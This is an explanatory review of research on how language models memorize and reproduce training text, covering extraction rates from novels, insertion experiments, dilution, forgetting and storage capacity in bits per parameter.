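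Far less of this text is extractable than memorized. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* had at least a 95% chance of appearing verbatim within 100,000 attempts, less than a fifth of what the model had memorized. Allowing up to five token edits raised the figure to 18.7%. Researchers obtained a near-complete copy of *Harry Potter* from the same model, but that is an extreme case.

The gap is so wide because generation probability is a product over 50 tokens. A passage at the threshold of 10⁻²¹ has a geometric mean probability of about 0.38 per token. None of Dan Brown's own prose in his newer novel exceeded that average, so a higher one is evidence of memorization. But a 95% chance of extraction within 100,000 attempts requires a generation probability of about 0.00003, which means averaging about 0.81 per token.

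How much text can be extracted also depends on the method. Cooper and colleagues searched systematically for likely continuations, using about as much compute as 20 random attempts per passage. The search recovered 10.4% of *The Da Vinci Code* verbatim, including some text that 100,000 random attempts would probably have missed.

The book results are less certain than those for Wikipedia. Each threshold is the highest score in a single control book, so its false-positive rate is unknown. A model may also have been trained on many reviews and summaries of a famous novel, which would make the novel's names and events easier to predict than those in a new book. Still, most of the result does not depend on borderline passages, because 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* remained above a threshold 100,000 times higher.

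### Completing text that was removed from the training data

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) challenge the whole approach in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. If a model can reproduce a passage that was never in its training data, reproducing a passage does not prove that the model trained on it.

Liu and colleagues trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. For each model, they collected the 50-token passages at the start of documents that it could complete from the first 25 tokens. The 1.6-billion-parameter model could complete about 152,000. For each set of passages, they then deleted every exact copy from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch. The new models could still complete as many as 40% of the deleted passages.

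Deleting any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the passages reduced the share the model could still complete to about 1%. Much of what remained followed simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. For each of a few randomly chosen passages that the model could still complete, the original corpus contained near-duplicates. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the exact-deletion experiment with OLMo 2 1B. Many of the passages that model could complete were licences and other boilerplate, which tend to circulate in slightly different versions.

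Cooper and colleagues reply that near-duplicates count as training data. On that view, a model that completes a deleted passage has still memorized it if near-copies remained in the training data, so the experiment is not a counterexample. They add that any extraction claim needs a baseline from unseen text, which would also account for passages that are simply upward-counting sequences.

The reply is convincing about extraction, but Liu and colleagues had already reported most of the facts behind it. They found no case where a model composed a deleted passage without help from similar text or an obvious pattern. They mainly criticize the common practice of deciding whether a passage was in the training data by looking for shared runs of words. Percy Liang of Stanford is an author of both papers, which disagree more about what counts as training on a text than about the evidence.

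In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues took recent texts of about 250 tokens and made up to 2,000 altered copies of each, for instance by replacing about half the tokens at random. After fine-tuning on the altered copies, even a model with 500 million parameters could reproduce one of the originals word for word. Randomly changing capitalization also worked well, but cutting a text into short chunks mostly failed. A filter that removes only exact matches could therefore leave enough altered copies in a corpus for a model to reconstruct the original. A single rare document with no near-copies would not pose this problem.

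### Guessed and recalled passages

Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2026), in *Guess or Recall?*, tried to separate prediction from memory among the passages that Pythia models complete exactly from a 32-token prefix. They call a passage guessed if it follows a repeating or counting template, or if its suffix overlaps heavily with its prefix, and they call the rest recalled. One guessed passage, a list of drawing commands in which only the numbers change, occurs just twice in the Pile, while a recalled passage from a news article about the Germanwings crash occurs 783 times.

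To test whether this division reflects anything inside the model, the researchers trained small classifiers to sort passages using only the model's attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each earlier token as it processes a text. The classifiers separated guessed, recalled and unmemorized passages with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of at least 89% for each category. Guessed passages stood out mainly in the model's lower layers, where direct links between prefix and suffix were visible, and recalled passages in its upper layers.

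An earlier scheme had a separate category for passages that models reproduce despite few copies and no template. The classifiers often confused these passages with other categories, scoring only 64.7%. Dentan and colleagues infer that memorization from a few copies may be an illusion, and that such passages either follow an unnoticed template or have near-duplicates in the corpus. They call duplication a necessary condition for verbatim memorization.

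If so, a model would be unlikely to memorize a hazardous document word for word when it occurs only once. But the evidence for the claim is indirect. A classifier's failure to tell two groups of passages apart does not show how many copies either group needed, and similar attention patterns could just as well mean that a model recalls rare and common passages in the same way. The study also examines only the attention layers of one model family. Finally, a model may have memorized a passage that it could also have predicted, such as a list.

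### Near-copies and partial memorization

Exact matching misses outputs that differ from the training text by a comma or a single word. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Llama 1 13B completes a passage of *The Great Gatsby* exactly in 14.3% of attempts. Greedy decoding produces a slightly different version, so the passage fails the standard test. The exact text and two near-copies together account for 35.8% of attempts.

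Adding up the probabilities of all the near-copies is difficult because there are so many. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion sequences differ from a 50-token suffix in at most two places. Random sampling could take about 100,000 attempts per passage to give a reliable estimate. The paper instead uses a form of beam search, which keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step and extends each with its most likely next tokens. The method then adds up the probabilities of the complete continuations that are close enough to the original. The result is a lower bound, because any near-copies the search missed could only increase the total.

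Counting near-copies raised the share of Wikipedia passages that count as extractable from OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%. For some passages, the chance of an exact copy was zero while the chance of a near-copy was above 85%. This matters for hazardous material because changing a conjunction would rarely make a protocol less useful. Changing a quantity might, but a count of token edits treats both changes alike. A model can also produce a near-copy by prediction alone more easily than an exact copy, so near-copies need a separate threshold. For *The Hunger Games*, allowing near-copies raised the threshold from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²⁶.

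Chen and Shokri's 90% figure for partial memorization does not use such a threshold. OLMo 2 32B completed nearly 2% of unseen 10-token Wikipedia suffixes perfectly, and it must have come close on more. Chen and Shokri's decoding method includes a kind of baseline. At each step it compares the model's probabilities with those of a reference model and favours the token whose probability has risen most, on the theory that training on the passage caused the rise. The correct token was often among the model's five or ten most probable tokens even when it was not the most probable.

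## Experiments that insert text a known number of times

Tests on finished models cannot separate the effect of repetition from the effect of easy text, because the passages with the most copies are largely boilerplate. Inserting text at random solves most of this problem. The researcher collects passages that do not occur in the corpus, draws lots to decide how many copies of each to add, and trains a model on the result. Because chance decides the number of copies, the passages with 64 copies are on average no easier than the passages with none. Any systematic difference between the two groups in the finished model must then come from the copies:

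effect of k copies = average score with k copies − average score with 0 copies

The score can be the loss, the extraction rate or any other measurement made on each passage. The passages that drew zero copies serve as better controls than newer Wikipedia entries, which may differ from older ones in subject or style. The drawback is the cost of training a language model for the purpose.

### Early evidence on single exposures

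Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, saved compute by starting from partly trained Pythia models. They continued training on the usual data with new sequences added at set intervals, and compared each model with a copy that continued training without them. The new sequences were 256 tokens long and came from web pages published after the Pile's cutoff date.

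To test a single exposure, Huang and colleagues placed a sequence in one batch, the set of examples a model processes before each parameter update. They then trained the model for 200 more updates, checking every ten updates how many consecutive tokens of the sequence it could reproduce. At its best, the 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced about 12 tokens, averaged over 16 sequences. When they shuffled the tokens in those sequences, it reproduced about 5. Recall also fell as batch size increased, and Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024 examples, compared with about 128 in these tests. They concluded that models of this size or smaller are extremely unlikely to memorize an arbitrary sequence after seeing it once in ordinary training.

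Repeating the text increased memorization, and better models needed fewer repetitions. After 20 exposures, a 2.8-billion-parameter model had memorized longer stretches than a 160-million-parameter model had after 40. At each size, versions from later in training memorized more than earlier ones.

Some passages in the Pile nevertheless seemed to be memorized from very few copies. In a sample of 5,000 sequences, 94% of those that the 6.9-billion-parameter model had memorized occurred at least once in every 5 million training examples, which works out at about 30 occurrences over Pythia's full training run. Huang and colleagues read through the other 6% by hand and found an explanation for each:

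| Kind of passage | Share of the rare cases |
|---|---|
| A template whose variable parts were usually in the prompt | 54% |
| A variant of more common text, with different spacing, punctuation or wording | 21% |
| A pattern, such as an ordered number sequence | 17% |
| A combination of frequent phrases, specified by the prompt | 8% |

In some cases, the model could already produce the passage before it came up in training. The hand-sorting involved judgement, and the sample was too small to rule out rare exceptions. But the insertion test does not depend on that judgement, and it supports the same conclusion.

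### Hubble

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch to study insertion. Their eight core models cover every combination of two model sizes (1 and 8 billion parameters), two corpus sizes (100 and 500 billion tokens of filtered web text) and two conditions (with and without inserted text).

The inserted text included short passages from popular and obscure Project Gutenberg books, passages from recent Wikipedia articles, invented biographies, court records, chat logs and benchmark questions. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, though some of the smaller sets used fewer distinct counts. To keep the counts accurate, they removed 7,540 documents that overlapped with the inserted text. The insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus and did not harm the models' general abilities. Three extra models, each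 trained with only one broad category of inserted text, gave matching results, so the categories hardly interfered with one another.

A low loss on a passage is the simplest sign that a model has seen it. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen inserted item has a lower loss than a randomly chosen item that was never inserted. Guessing would score 0.5. All the models in the table trained on 500 billion tokens, and the exam questions come from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice benchmark.

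| Text | Model | 1 copy | 4 copies | 16 copies | 64 copies | 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure books | 1B | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Obscure books | 8B | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Biographies | 1B | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Biographies | 8B | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Exam questions | 1B | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Exam questions | 8B | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

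A single copy of a text has little detectable effect on a model's losses. The larger model scored 0.54 on book passages, barely above the 0.52 that an 8-billion-parameter model scored on the same comparison without having seen any of them. With 64 copies, the larger model's losses separate seen from unseen text almost perfectly.

The larger model also memorized from fewer copies. On book passages, it scored the same with 16 copies as the smaller model did with 64, and the ratio was similar for the other two kinds of text. Eight times the parameters therefore had roughly the same effect as four times the copies. A book's popularity mattered much less, even though popular books are discussed more elsewhere on the web. The smaller models memorized popular and obscure books equally well, and the larger ones showed only a slight difference.

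### Low loss and exact reproduction

The number of copies at which memorization becomes detectable depends on the test. For Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, Wei and colleagues found a significant difference in loss at 4 copies, but no difference in exact reproduction of 100 tokens from a 50-token prompt until 16. The loss comparison averages over a large group of passages and can detect a shift too small to make any one of them extractable, so the result at 4 copies does not show that the model can recall a passage.

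Other insertion experiments also find little exact reproduction at low copy counts. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens. The training data included book excerpts, with 500 excerpts at each copy count from 1 to 128. When prompted with 50 tokens of an excerpt, no model reproduced a long stretch of what followed exactly if the excerpt had fewer than 8 copies. With 8 copies, the largest model reproduced 50 tokens of 2 excerpts. With 128 copies, it reproduced 8,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short story, for 248 of the 500 excerpts, while the 3-billion-parameter model did so for only 3.

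These prompts came from the very start of a training sequence. Recall dropped sharply when Xu and colleagues took the prompt from further in, even if they made it longer. von Arx and Dieudonné also recovered more from the openings of their inserted excerpts than from random positions. They had balanced their groups of excerpts by how predictable each excerpt was to a model that had not seen it. Their conventional 3-billion-parameter model gave a generation probability of at least 0.1% to only about 1% of the 32-token spans they tested across all copy counts from 1 to 128, and to very few of the spans with low copy counts.

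*Position* (2026), which calls for more research on how models change during training, cites such results to support the view that verbatim memorization needs substantial repetition.

### What one exposure leaves behind

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) found that one exposure to a document leaves a trace in a model, and measured its size. They used OLMo 2 1B, which the Allen Institute for AI trained on 4 trillion tokens and then on a final stage of 50 billion. The institute had published enough detail for them to repeat the final stage with the same data in the same order, except for 0.135% of the tokens, which they replaced with new documents. To select these, they paired candidate documents of similar source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair to insert. They used the institute's own model, which had seen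 neither document in a pair, as the comparison.

For 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document appeared once, the average log probability per token rose by 0.0221 more for the inserted document than for its partner. That makes each token about 2% more probable. Over a 50-token suffix the gain compounds to a factor of

e^(50 × 0.0221) ≈ 3

A suffix's generation probability would rise from 10⁻³⁵ to 3 × 10⁻³⁵, which would not help anyone extract it. The effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, reaching 0.726 per token at the maximum of 32. By the same arithmetic, 32 copies would multiply the suffix's probability by about 6 × 10¹⁵ and still leave it near 10⁻¹⁹. These figures are averages over whole documents, and some passages will gain far more, but they explain how loss can change measurably long before a model can recite the text.

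The trace is also hard to detect in any one document. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, but with a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unseen documents, the main test caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones. The number of copies needed for the test to catch most scientific papers was somewhere between 4 and 8. Short, formulaic posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange were easier to detect, and a separate threshold for them caught 52% after one exposure.

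Without the held-out partners, Banaei and colleagues would have overstated the average effect of an exposure by about a factor of two. Scientific papers that were in neither model's training data still became more probable, by 0.042 per token, probably because the altered training data contained many similar papers. This gain was nearly twice the effect of inserting a paper.

### Dilution in a larger corpus

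A model memorizes less from a fixed number of copies when the rest of the corpus is larger. Wei and colleagues inserted the same text into the 100-billion-token and 500-billion-token corpora, and on nearly all tests the 8-billion-parameter model memorized less from the larger corpus when the number of copies was the same. The effect must be fairly strong, because the model trained on more data is also the better language model, and Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that better models memorize more readily.

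The spacing between copies probably explains much of this. A passage with 16 copies appears about once every 3,000 updates in the shorter run and once every 15,000 in the longer one. Between copies, updates on other text partly overwrite what the model has learned from the passage.

Wei and colleagues conclude that memorization depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus. Their comparison of two corpus sizes shows that the same number of copies leads to less memorization in a larger corpus, but it doesn't establish an exact rule. If only relative frequency mattered, a corpus five times as large would require five times as many copies for the same memorization, but the actual number could be higher or lower.

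*Apertus* (2025) describes a test on a much larger scale, using open models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Their training data ran to trillions of tokens and included book excerpts repeated up to 128 times. When prompted with up to 5,000 tokens of an excerpt, the models produced continuations that matched the original no better than they matched unrelated books. However, the developers used Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the loss so that the model never learns to predict a complete passage. The result shows that a developer can suppress verbatim memorization in a 70-billion-parameter model, but it does not show how much dilution contributed.

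### Forgetting during training

The timing of the copies matters too. Wei and colleagues trained six more 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, confining the insertions to one half or one quarter of training. When the text appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model showed no sign of having memorized it. When it appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when the copies were spread over the whole run. In versions of the single-quarter models saved during training, memorization of text with 256 copies rose while the copies were being inserted, peaked after the last one and then declined.

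Studies of finished models can easily exaggerate forgetting. If researchers select passages because one saved version of a model can complete them, other versions will tend to do worse by chance alone. In *Train Once, Answer All*, for example, the share of selected passages that OLMo 2 1B could complete was highest in the version used to select them. Random insertion avoids this problem because the choice of passages does not depend on what any model can do.

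Wei and colleagues recommend placing sensitive text early in training. The experiment by Banaei and colleagues makes that advice less certain. They scored every document at 24 points in the final training stage and found that early documents did fade, but also that they started higher:

| When the document appeared | Gain per token at the next check | Share left at the end | Gain left at the end |
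|---|---|---|---|
| Before update 4,000 | 0.084 | 21% | 0.018 |
| After update 20,000 | 0.022 | 82% | 0.018 |

(The last column multiplies the two before it. Because the next check came on average 495 updates after the exposure, the shares are upper limits.)

The learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the parameters, fell steadily to zero over this stage. An early document therefore changed the parameters more, but its effect had longer to fade, and the two effects almost cancelled. In Hubble the learning rate fell only to a tenth of its peak, so late documents still changed the parameters a fair amount. Hubble's earliest insertions also came when the model had hardly learned any language, whereas OLMo 2 had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. Either difference could explain the conflicting results, and no experiment has varied them separately. *Apertus* reports a possible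 effect in the opposite direction to Hubble's, with text from the first 9 trillion tokens retained better than text from the next 3 trillion. This evidence is weak because neither Apertus model reproduced the inserted text above the baseline.

Further training of other kinds may remove less. Banaei and colleagues put both of their models through the full procedure that turns OLMo 2 into a chatbot, and 89% of the average effect of a single exposure remained. A model that fails to reproduce a passage in a test also may not have lost it for good. Duan and colleagues found that Pythia 1B seemed to forget passages and then recovered them without a new exposure. No one has tried to revive the early insertions in Hubble in the same way.

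### Exact copies and paraphrases

A hazardous fact on the web is likely to appear in several wordings. To see how this affects learning, Wei and colleagues trained two more models, with 1 and 8 billion parameters, on data in which every copy of a biography was a different paraphrase. Another language model wrote the paraphrases, and a program checked that each one contained all the facts.

When the test supplied the rest of the biography and asked for one missing fact, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on exact copies chose correctly every time, and the one trained on paraphrases chose correctly 89% of the time. But when the test supplied only the person's name, the model trained on paraphrases did better on biographies with many copies.

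This suggests that a model trained on exact copies mainly learns to recite them, and that varying the wording helps it learn facts it can use elsewhere. But the advantage of paraphrasing appeared only in the larger model and depended on how the researchers asked for the facts. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases could not generate the facts at all. Both models also scored no better than chance on the original MMLU exam questions after training on reworded versions that included the answers.

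Recall also varied between facts from the same biography. The models trained on exact copies could often produce an email address from the name alone, perhaps because the address resembled the name. They could complete a random identification code when given the whole biography, but never from the name alone. A model can therefore learn some facts from a document in a usable form, but recall others only when prompted with the original wording.

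Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, found further evidence that varied text helps models learn facts. They invented events, had a language model write news reports, blog posts, encyclopedia entries and other documents about each one, and mixed these into the data for further training of existing Llama and Gemma models. The models' accuracy on questions about the events improved least after training on structured lists of the facts, although lists state them most directly, and improved more after training on the varied documents. When invented text made up half or more of the training data, the models seemed only to memorize it verbatim. Some results, however, suggested that the models had learned what the invented world was generally like rather than particular facts, so better scores may partly reflect better guessing.

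If the pattern holds, counting exact copies will underestimate how well a model learns a fact that many authors describe in their own words. An extraction test would also miss this knowledge, because the model can know the fact without reproducing any one document.

### Small models and small corpora

All these experiments except Apertus used models of at most 8 billion parameters. Hubble's larger corpus has 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth of the 15 trillion that Meta used for Llama 3, which already dates from 2024. Banaei and colleagues started from a model already trained on 4 trillion tokens, but it had only 1 billion parameters and they altered only the last 50 billion tokens.

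Larger models memorize text from fewer copies, but each copy has less effect in a larger corpus, and developers increase model size and corpus size together. If memorization depended only on how often a text appears relative to corpus size, 16 copies in Hubble's smaller corpus of 100 billion tokens would correspond to 2,400 copies in 15 trillion tokens. A model with hundreds of billions of parameters might need far fewer, but no insertion experiment has tested a model that large.

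The inserted text is also tidier than web text. Wei and colleagues never split an inserted passage between two training sequences, and Banaei and colleagues began every document at the start of one, which may make memorization easier to detect. Most of the experiments repeat exact copies, whereas real documents circulate as excerpts and edited versions. None of the experiments inserted a hazardous protocol, so applying their results to one means assuming that a model learns it much as it learns a novel, a scientific paper or an invented biography.

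## How much a model can store, and how fast

The insertion experiments show that a model retains little of a passage after seeing only a few copies. The model may lack room for the passage, or it may have seen it too few times. Knowing the model's capacity, the amount of information it can store, helps to separate these explanations. Researchers measure capacity in bits per parameter, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

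### Measuring capacity with random data

Ordinary text is a poor test of capacity, because a model can predict much of it without storing it. In *How much can language models memorize?*, first released in 2025, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues avoided this problem by training models on random sequences. One random sequence doesn't help a model predict another, so the model can beat chance only by storing the data.

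Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, adapted the method and give a simple formula for the amount stored. If an item is one of V equally likely possibilities and the model gives the correct one a probability p, the model has stored

log₂ V + log₂ p bits

about that item. For a random binary digit, a probability of 0.5 gives 0 bits, 0.9 gives 0.85 and certainty gives 1. The researcher adds this up over the whole dataset, then repeats the training with larger datasets until the total stops rising. That maximum is the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters, and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

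### Why the estimates differ

Other groups have found lower figures with other kinds of random data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and gender. These attributes total 47.6 bits per person, excluding the name. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, used 100,000 random strings of 100 binary digits. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest model that could perfectly memorize a given set of random three-part facts in the form "Paris, capital of, France".

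| Study | Times each item appeared | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Fewer as the dataset grew | 3.6 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 1,000 | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | 100 | 1 |
| Basareh and colleagues (six largest datasets) | Up to 40,000 | 2.0 to 2.2 |
| Song and Ye | Varied | 0.8 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Varied with the string's frequency | 0.5 to 1 |

Differences in training time explain part of the spread in the estimates. Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate halved when they cut the exposures from 1,000 to 100. In the larger of Nguyen and colleagues' two designs, the rarest strings appeared only about 40 times, and the loss was still falling when training stopped. But more training does not explain the highest estimate, because Basareh and colleagues allowed up to 40,000 exposures and still found only about 2 bits.

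The studies also score memorization differently. Basareh and colleagues required a model to get every fact right. Nguyen and colleagues counted a string as 100 stored bits if the model predicted at least 90% of its digits, and as zero bits otherwise. Morris and colleagues, like Song and Ye, gave credit for partial knowledge, which should raise an estimate, yet Song and Ye's figure is among the lowest. Song and Ye used small, two-layer models, and Basareh and colleagues found that training settings can matter a great deal. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the network size needed to store the facts (excluding its table of token vectors) grew faster than the number of facts. With fuller tuning, it grew much more slowly. No one has run all these methods on the same models, so the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits remains unexplained.

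Basareh and colleagues present their result as a sign that language models may hold far more than earlier estimates suggest. The width of their smallest successful model (how many numbers it uses to represent each token) grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, N:

width ≈ 2.76 × ln(N + 80.6) − 10.1

As the number of facts grew from 45 to 49,920, the width rose from about 3 to 19. At the largest size, the network had 4,617 parameters for some 700,000 bits of facts, or about 150 bits per parameter, far more than a 16-bit parameter could hold. But this count leaves out the table of token vectors, which held another 316,000 parameters because every person, place or thing in the data had its own token. Including them lowers the figure to 2.2 bits per parameter. In a separate test with 9,216 facts, shrinking the vocabulary by a factor of 48 raised the width from 6 to 45, but storage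 across all parameters was still roughly 1.8 bits per parameter. The logarithmic law therefore mostly reflects how parameters are divided between the token table and the rest of the network, and the total storage per parameter is close to Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate also covers knowledge that a model can use. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, models trained on biographies with varied wording could answer questions about the other half. When each biography had a single fixed wording, the models stored almost as many bits but could answer almost no questions. The Hubble experiments found a less extreme version of this effect with exact copies and paraphrases.

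Rounding a trained model's parameters from 16 bits to 8 had a negligible effect on capacity in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, but rounding them to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. People often run open-weight models in compressed form, and at 8 bits these models should lose little of what the original stored.

### How much of a corpus fits

A model with 70 billion parameters, at 3.6 bits each, can store 252 billion bits, or about 31 gigabytes. If its training corpus has 15 trillion tokens, as Llama 3's did, that leaves

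(70 × 10⁹ × 3.6) / (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.017 bits per token

At 2 bits per parameter it is 0.009.

The number of bits needed to store a token depends on how well the model can predict it from general patterns. If those patterns give the correct token a probability of one in eight, storing it takes 3 bits (log₂ 8). At a rough average of 3 bits per token for prose, the model could store 84 billion tokens, or just under 0.6% of the corpus, and only if it used no capacity for grammar, general knowledge or anything else. Most of the corpus therefore cannot be stored in the model word for word.

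Extraction tests can still give higher rates, because a licence that appears a thousand times in the corpus is counted a thousand times but stored only once. Such boilerplate also takes far less than 3 bits per token to store.

A single document needs very little room. Ten pages of 500 words come to about 6,700 tokens, or 20,000 bits:

20,000 / 3.6 ≈ 5,600 parameters

This is less than a ten-millionth of the model. Even at the lowest estimate of 0.5 bits per parameter, the document would need only 40,000 parameters. An 80,000-word novel would take about 90,000 at the higher estimate, so there is nothing paradoxical about Llama 3.1 70B holding nearly all of a *Harry Potter* book and very little of its corpus as a whole. (These parameters would not form a block that someone could find and delete. Allen-Zhu and Li report that removing the last layer of a nearly full model can destroy much more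 than that layer's share of the knowledge.)

A model therefore can't memorize all of its training data, but its limited capacity doesn't stop it from memorizing any given document. If a model fails to memorize a hazardous protocol, lack of capacity is probably not the reason.

The rate of learning is a much tighter constraint than storage capacity. In the experiment that repeated OLMo 2's final training stage, one exposure raised the log probability of a document by an average of 0.0221 nats (0.032 bits) per token. Over 6,700 tokens, that comes to about 210 bits, or 1% of the information needed to store the ten-page document. This is an average for a small model, but it shows that a model can have ample capacity for a document and still learn almost none of it from one exposure.

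Other text in the corpus can slow the learning further, as the dilution experiments also showed. Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven-eighths of the training data with biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared at most once. The amount stored about people who appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Even after 1,000 appearances, it was still lower by a factor of 1.3 than after 100 appearances without the extra text. When the extra biographies covered only 1,000 people, each repeated many times, there was no loss.

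This competition affects some rare facts less than others. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special marker at the start of each useful biography, the 20-fold loss shrank to a twofold one, because the models learned to favour text with the marker. A site's name at the top of a page might have the same effect. If so, a model could learn a hazardous paper more easily from a site full of reliable facts than from an obscure forum, even with the same number of exposures.

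### Models learn to memorize faster

In the Hubble experiments, larger models needed fewer copies of a passage to memorize it. Their greater capacity does not obviously explain this, since a short passage takes up a negligible share of even a smaller model.

Song and Ye propose that speed depends on how full the model will be once it has learned the whole dataset. In their experiments, the number of passes over a random dataset that a model needed to memorize it was about

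12 × e^(11.1 f)

where f is the dataset's size in bits divided by the model's capacity. A dataset that fills half the capacity takes about 3,100 passes. In a model five times larger, it fills a tenth and takes about 37. Song and Ye fitted this curve only for datasets that filled between 2% and 51% of a model's capacity. A web-scale corpus would fill a large language model more than a hundred times over, so the formula cannot predict how fast such a model memorizes.

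They also found that a model with enough capacity to memorize its training data does not always do so. They trained small models on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Models with more than enough capacity often learned the rule without first memorizing the examples. Larger models memorized first, starting at roughly the size where storing random data became faster than learning to divide.

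Nguyen and colleagues found a second reason for faster memorization, which is that models get better at memorizing with practice. They call this meta-memorization. Their random strings followed a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common string appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Models memorized the common strings first, as one would expect. But the rarer strings, which models memorized later in training, needed fewer presentations. In 12-layer models the number of presentations fell with a string's rank k as

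n ∝ k^(−0.7)

so a string ten times rarer needed only a fifth as many.

This implies that each presentation stored more as training went on. Suppose the amount stored per presentation grows with training time t as t^β. A string of rank k appears in proportion to 1/k, so it reaches the n presentations it needs at a time proportional to n × k, or k^0.3. By then, the total stored has grown as t^(β+1). The string's 1/k share of that total must reach 100 bits, so 0.3 × (β + 1) = 1 and β is about 2.3. One-layer models, where the exponent was 0.85 instead of 0.7, give a β of nearly 6. Because β is so sensitive to the fitted exponent, the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

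Nguyen and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing every string with a new random one after 40,000 training steps. Accuracy immediately fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen at the start. The new strings had nothing in common with the old ones, so the models must have learned something about how to memorize. Song and Ye's explanation does not cover this case, because neither the model nor the dataset had changed in size. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some of the new strings after a single presentation, but most strings needed more.

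The speed-up seems to come from different parts of the model doing different jobs. Each layer of a transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, has an attention part that carries information between positions in the text and a feed-forward part that processes each position separately. By the end of training on the new strings, the one-layer models had forgotten the old ones. Nguyen and colleagues then combined the feed-forward weights saved before the switch with the final attention weights. The hybrid predicted the old strings better than chance, which suggests that the feed-forward part stored much of the model's information about particular strings.

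The attention part had learned something more general than the feed-forward part. Early in training, a simple classifier using the attention output could tell 1,000 unfamiliar strings apart with over 80% accuracy, and its accuracy kept rising, while a classifier using the feed-forward output never reached 50%. Nguyen and colleagues also froze the attention weights at various points and trained only the feed-forward part on new strings. The better the frozen attention distinguished strings, the faster the model memorized them. Attention therefore seems to learn a reusable way of identifying strings, so the model only has to learn each new string's continuation. A larger model has more attention heads to carry this information, which would explain why it memorizes faster.

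Attention layers can evidently store facts too, but they take longer to learn them. When Allen-Zhu and Li removed all the feed-forward layers from their models, the models still stored about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures. After 100 exposures, they stored less than two-thirds as much as complete models.

These results fit the finding by Huang and colleagues that later versions of Pythia memorize new web text more readily than earlier ones. A better grasp of English could explain the Pythia result, but that explanation does not apply to random digits. The single-exposure cases are a weaker guide to commercial models because they come from a one-layer model trained at a constant learning rate on strings of one fixed length, whereas developers usually lower the learning rate during training. The experiment does show that the number of exposures needed to memorize a passage does not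 depend only on the passage. A count from a small or briefly trained model may therefore be too high for a larger model trained for longer.

### When accuracy requires memorization

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that memorizing single examples can be necessary, so better training methods might not eliminate it. His argument concerns classification, such as naming the bird in a photograph. A label counts as memorized if a model gets it right after training on that example and would probably get it wrong otherwise.

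Feldman observes that most categories contain many subgroups, such as an unusual species seen from behind, and that many of these are rare, so a dataset of n examples will include many subgroups only once. He assumes that a model cannot infer the label of such an example from the rest of the data, and that learning it improves predictions for the whole subgroup. Learning the example is worthwhile if its subgroup makes up about 1/n of all cases, but useless if it is an outlier that will never recur. The model cannot distinguish these two kinds from a single example, so it has to memorize both to benefit from the first.

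The cost of not memorizing is the average frequency of subgroups that appear exactly once. Feldman works it out for 50,000 subgroups with Zipf frequencies and a dataset of 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples are the only one from their subgroup, and failing to learn one adds about 0.47/50,000 to the error rate. With ten classes, a model can guess a tenth of these labels correctly, so ignoring them all costs

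0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9 ≈ 0.07

That is 7 percentage points, on top of an error rate of about 15% for the best possible learner.

Some evidence from image classifiers supports this. Differential privacy prevents a model from memorizing individual labels, and Feldman cites a study in which it cut accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%. He and Chiyuan Zhang later found that removing memorized examples from the training data made image classifiers significantly less accurate.

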